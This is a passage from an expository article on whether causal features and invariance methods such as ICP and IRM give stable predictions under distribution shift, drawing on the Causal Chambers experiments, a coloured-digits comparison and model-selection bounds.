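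Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or there were hidden confounders. Another explanation is possible, at least if each feature was measured separately. A direct cause can look unstable on its own, as exposure did in the outdoor work example, because only the full set of direct causes has to be stable.

If researchers keep only the datasets on which unstable features do harm, they can learn which methods cope with such changes, but not how common the changes are. Nastl and Hardt's tasks are better evidence of how common they are, though they aren't a random sample of real applications either. Someone predicting incomes in a new region has good reason to use all the features unless they have a specific reason to expect some to become misleading.

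Nastl and Hardt mention some cases where causal methods may help, including predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting deaths in hospital after the clinical information system changes. They also point to promising results on images in Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest building benchmarks around natural interventions such as a pandemic.

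### A machine with known causes

In most real datasets the causes are uncertain, so a poor result might only mean that the researchers chose the wrong features. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, removed this uncertainty by building two computer-controlled devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. Physical laws and additional experiments establish what affects what in each device, and the computer can change one part at a time.

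One test in the light tunnel used linear regressions to predict a light sensor's reading from other measurements. The sensor's known causes include the red, green and blue settings of the light source. Regressions with more and more features were fitted, then tested under changes to the light source, the settings of other sensors and the angle of a polarising filter. The regression on the three colour settings was the most stable across all the environments. Regressions with additional, non-causal features had a smaller training error but a larger error wherever the changes affected those features, directly or indirectly.

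This result matches the theory's prediction and confirms that the effect occurs outside simulations. But the researchers supplied the regression with the known causes, so the test supports the claim that causes give stable predictions without testing whether ICP or IRM can find them. They also chose changes that left the sensor's mechanism intact, and nobody can guarantee the equivalent for a new hospital or region.

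Finding the causes was harder, even here. Two standard algorithms for recovering causal graphs found the strong linear effects of the light source but did poorly on the nonlinear effects of the filters. A third algorithm, for measurements over time, did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel data, although the data matched the setting it was designed for.

### Three explanations for the weak results

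One explanation is that the changes are too mild. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt also found that causal features gave the best accuracy outside the training environments only after a strong change. If this is the whole explanation, ICP and IRM may work as intended and still not be worth using. With labelled data from the new environment, researchers can check whether the best rule there weights the non-causal features very differently than the best rule in training does.

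Another explanation is that the recorded causes are incomplete. Nastl and Hardt's strict definition counted five of the 7,491 features in the intensive-care tasks as causal, and it is hard to believe these include everything that affects a patient's survival. Even their wider groups of features can't include unrecorded causes. They also mention that smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but much less in California, so a causal effect may depend on local conditions. In such cases, the distribution of the target given the "causal" features should differ between environments, and no training method can make it stable.

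The methods may also fail to find stable features that do exist. Zhou and colleagues tested this on coloured digits by including a model trained on grey pictures, which can't use the colour:

| Training examples | Grey pictures | IRM | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0% | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 2,000 | 93.0% | 91.0% | 90.0% |

With 500 examples, removing the colour improves accuracy by 13 points, but IRM achieves only 3 of those points, even though the stable feature is present in the data. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) split the error into components to find where such methods fail. One failure they describe is a representation that is invariant in the training environments but not in new ones. Zhou and colleagues think the changes in DomainBed are especially difficult for invariance methods because they are subtle and involve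 many dimensions.

These explanations can all be true of the same dataset. Kostin and colleagues attribute the poor results to two of the problems discussed earlier: the training environments usually don't identify the invariant features, and those features may predict weakly in the environment of interest. They study the case where the researcher also has a few labelled examples from the new environment. The researcher then uses causal knowledge to list candidate feature sets, fits a linear rule for each on the large training data, and uses the new examples to help choose among the rules.

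With M rules and n new examples, this works if the best rule's error is lower than the others' by at least about log(M)/n, provided that there are enough training data and the features don't change too drastically. Halving the difference doubles the number of examples needed. It may quadruple the number with ordinary cross-validation, which picks the rule that does best on held-out examples. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably pick the best rule when the difference is smaller, although choosing the wrong one then adds little error. In linear models, large changes of environment produce large differences between the rules, so causal knowledge helps most when the new environment is very different.
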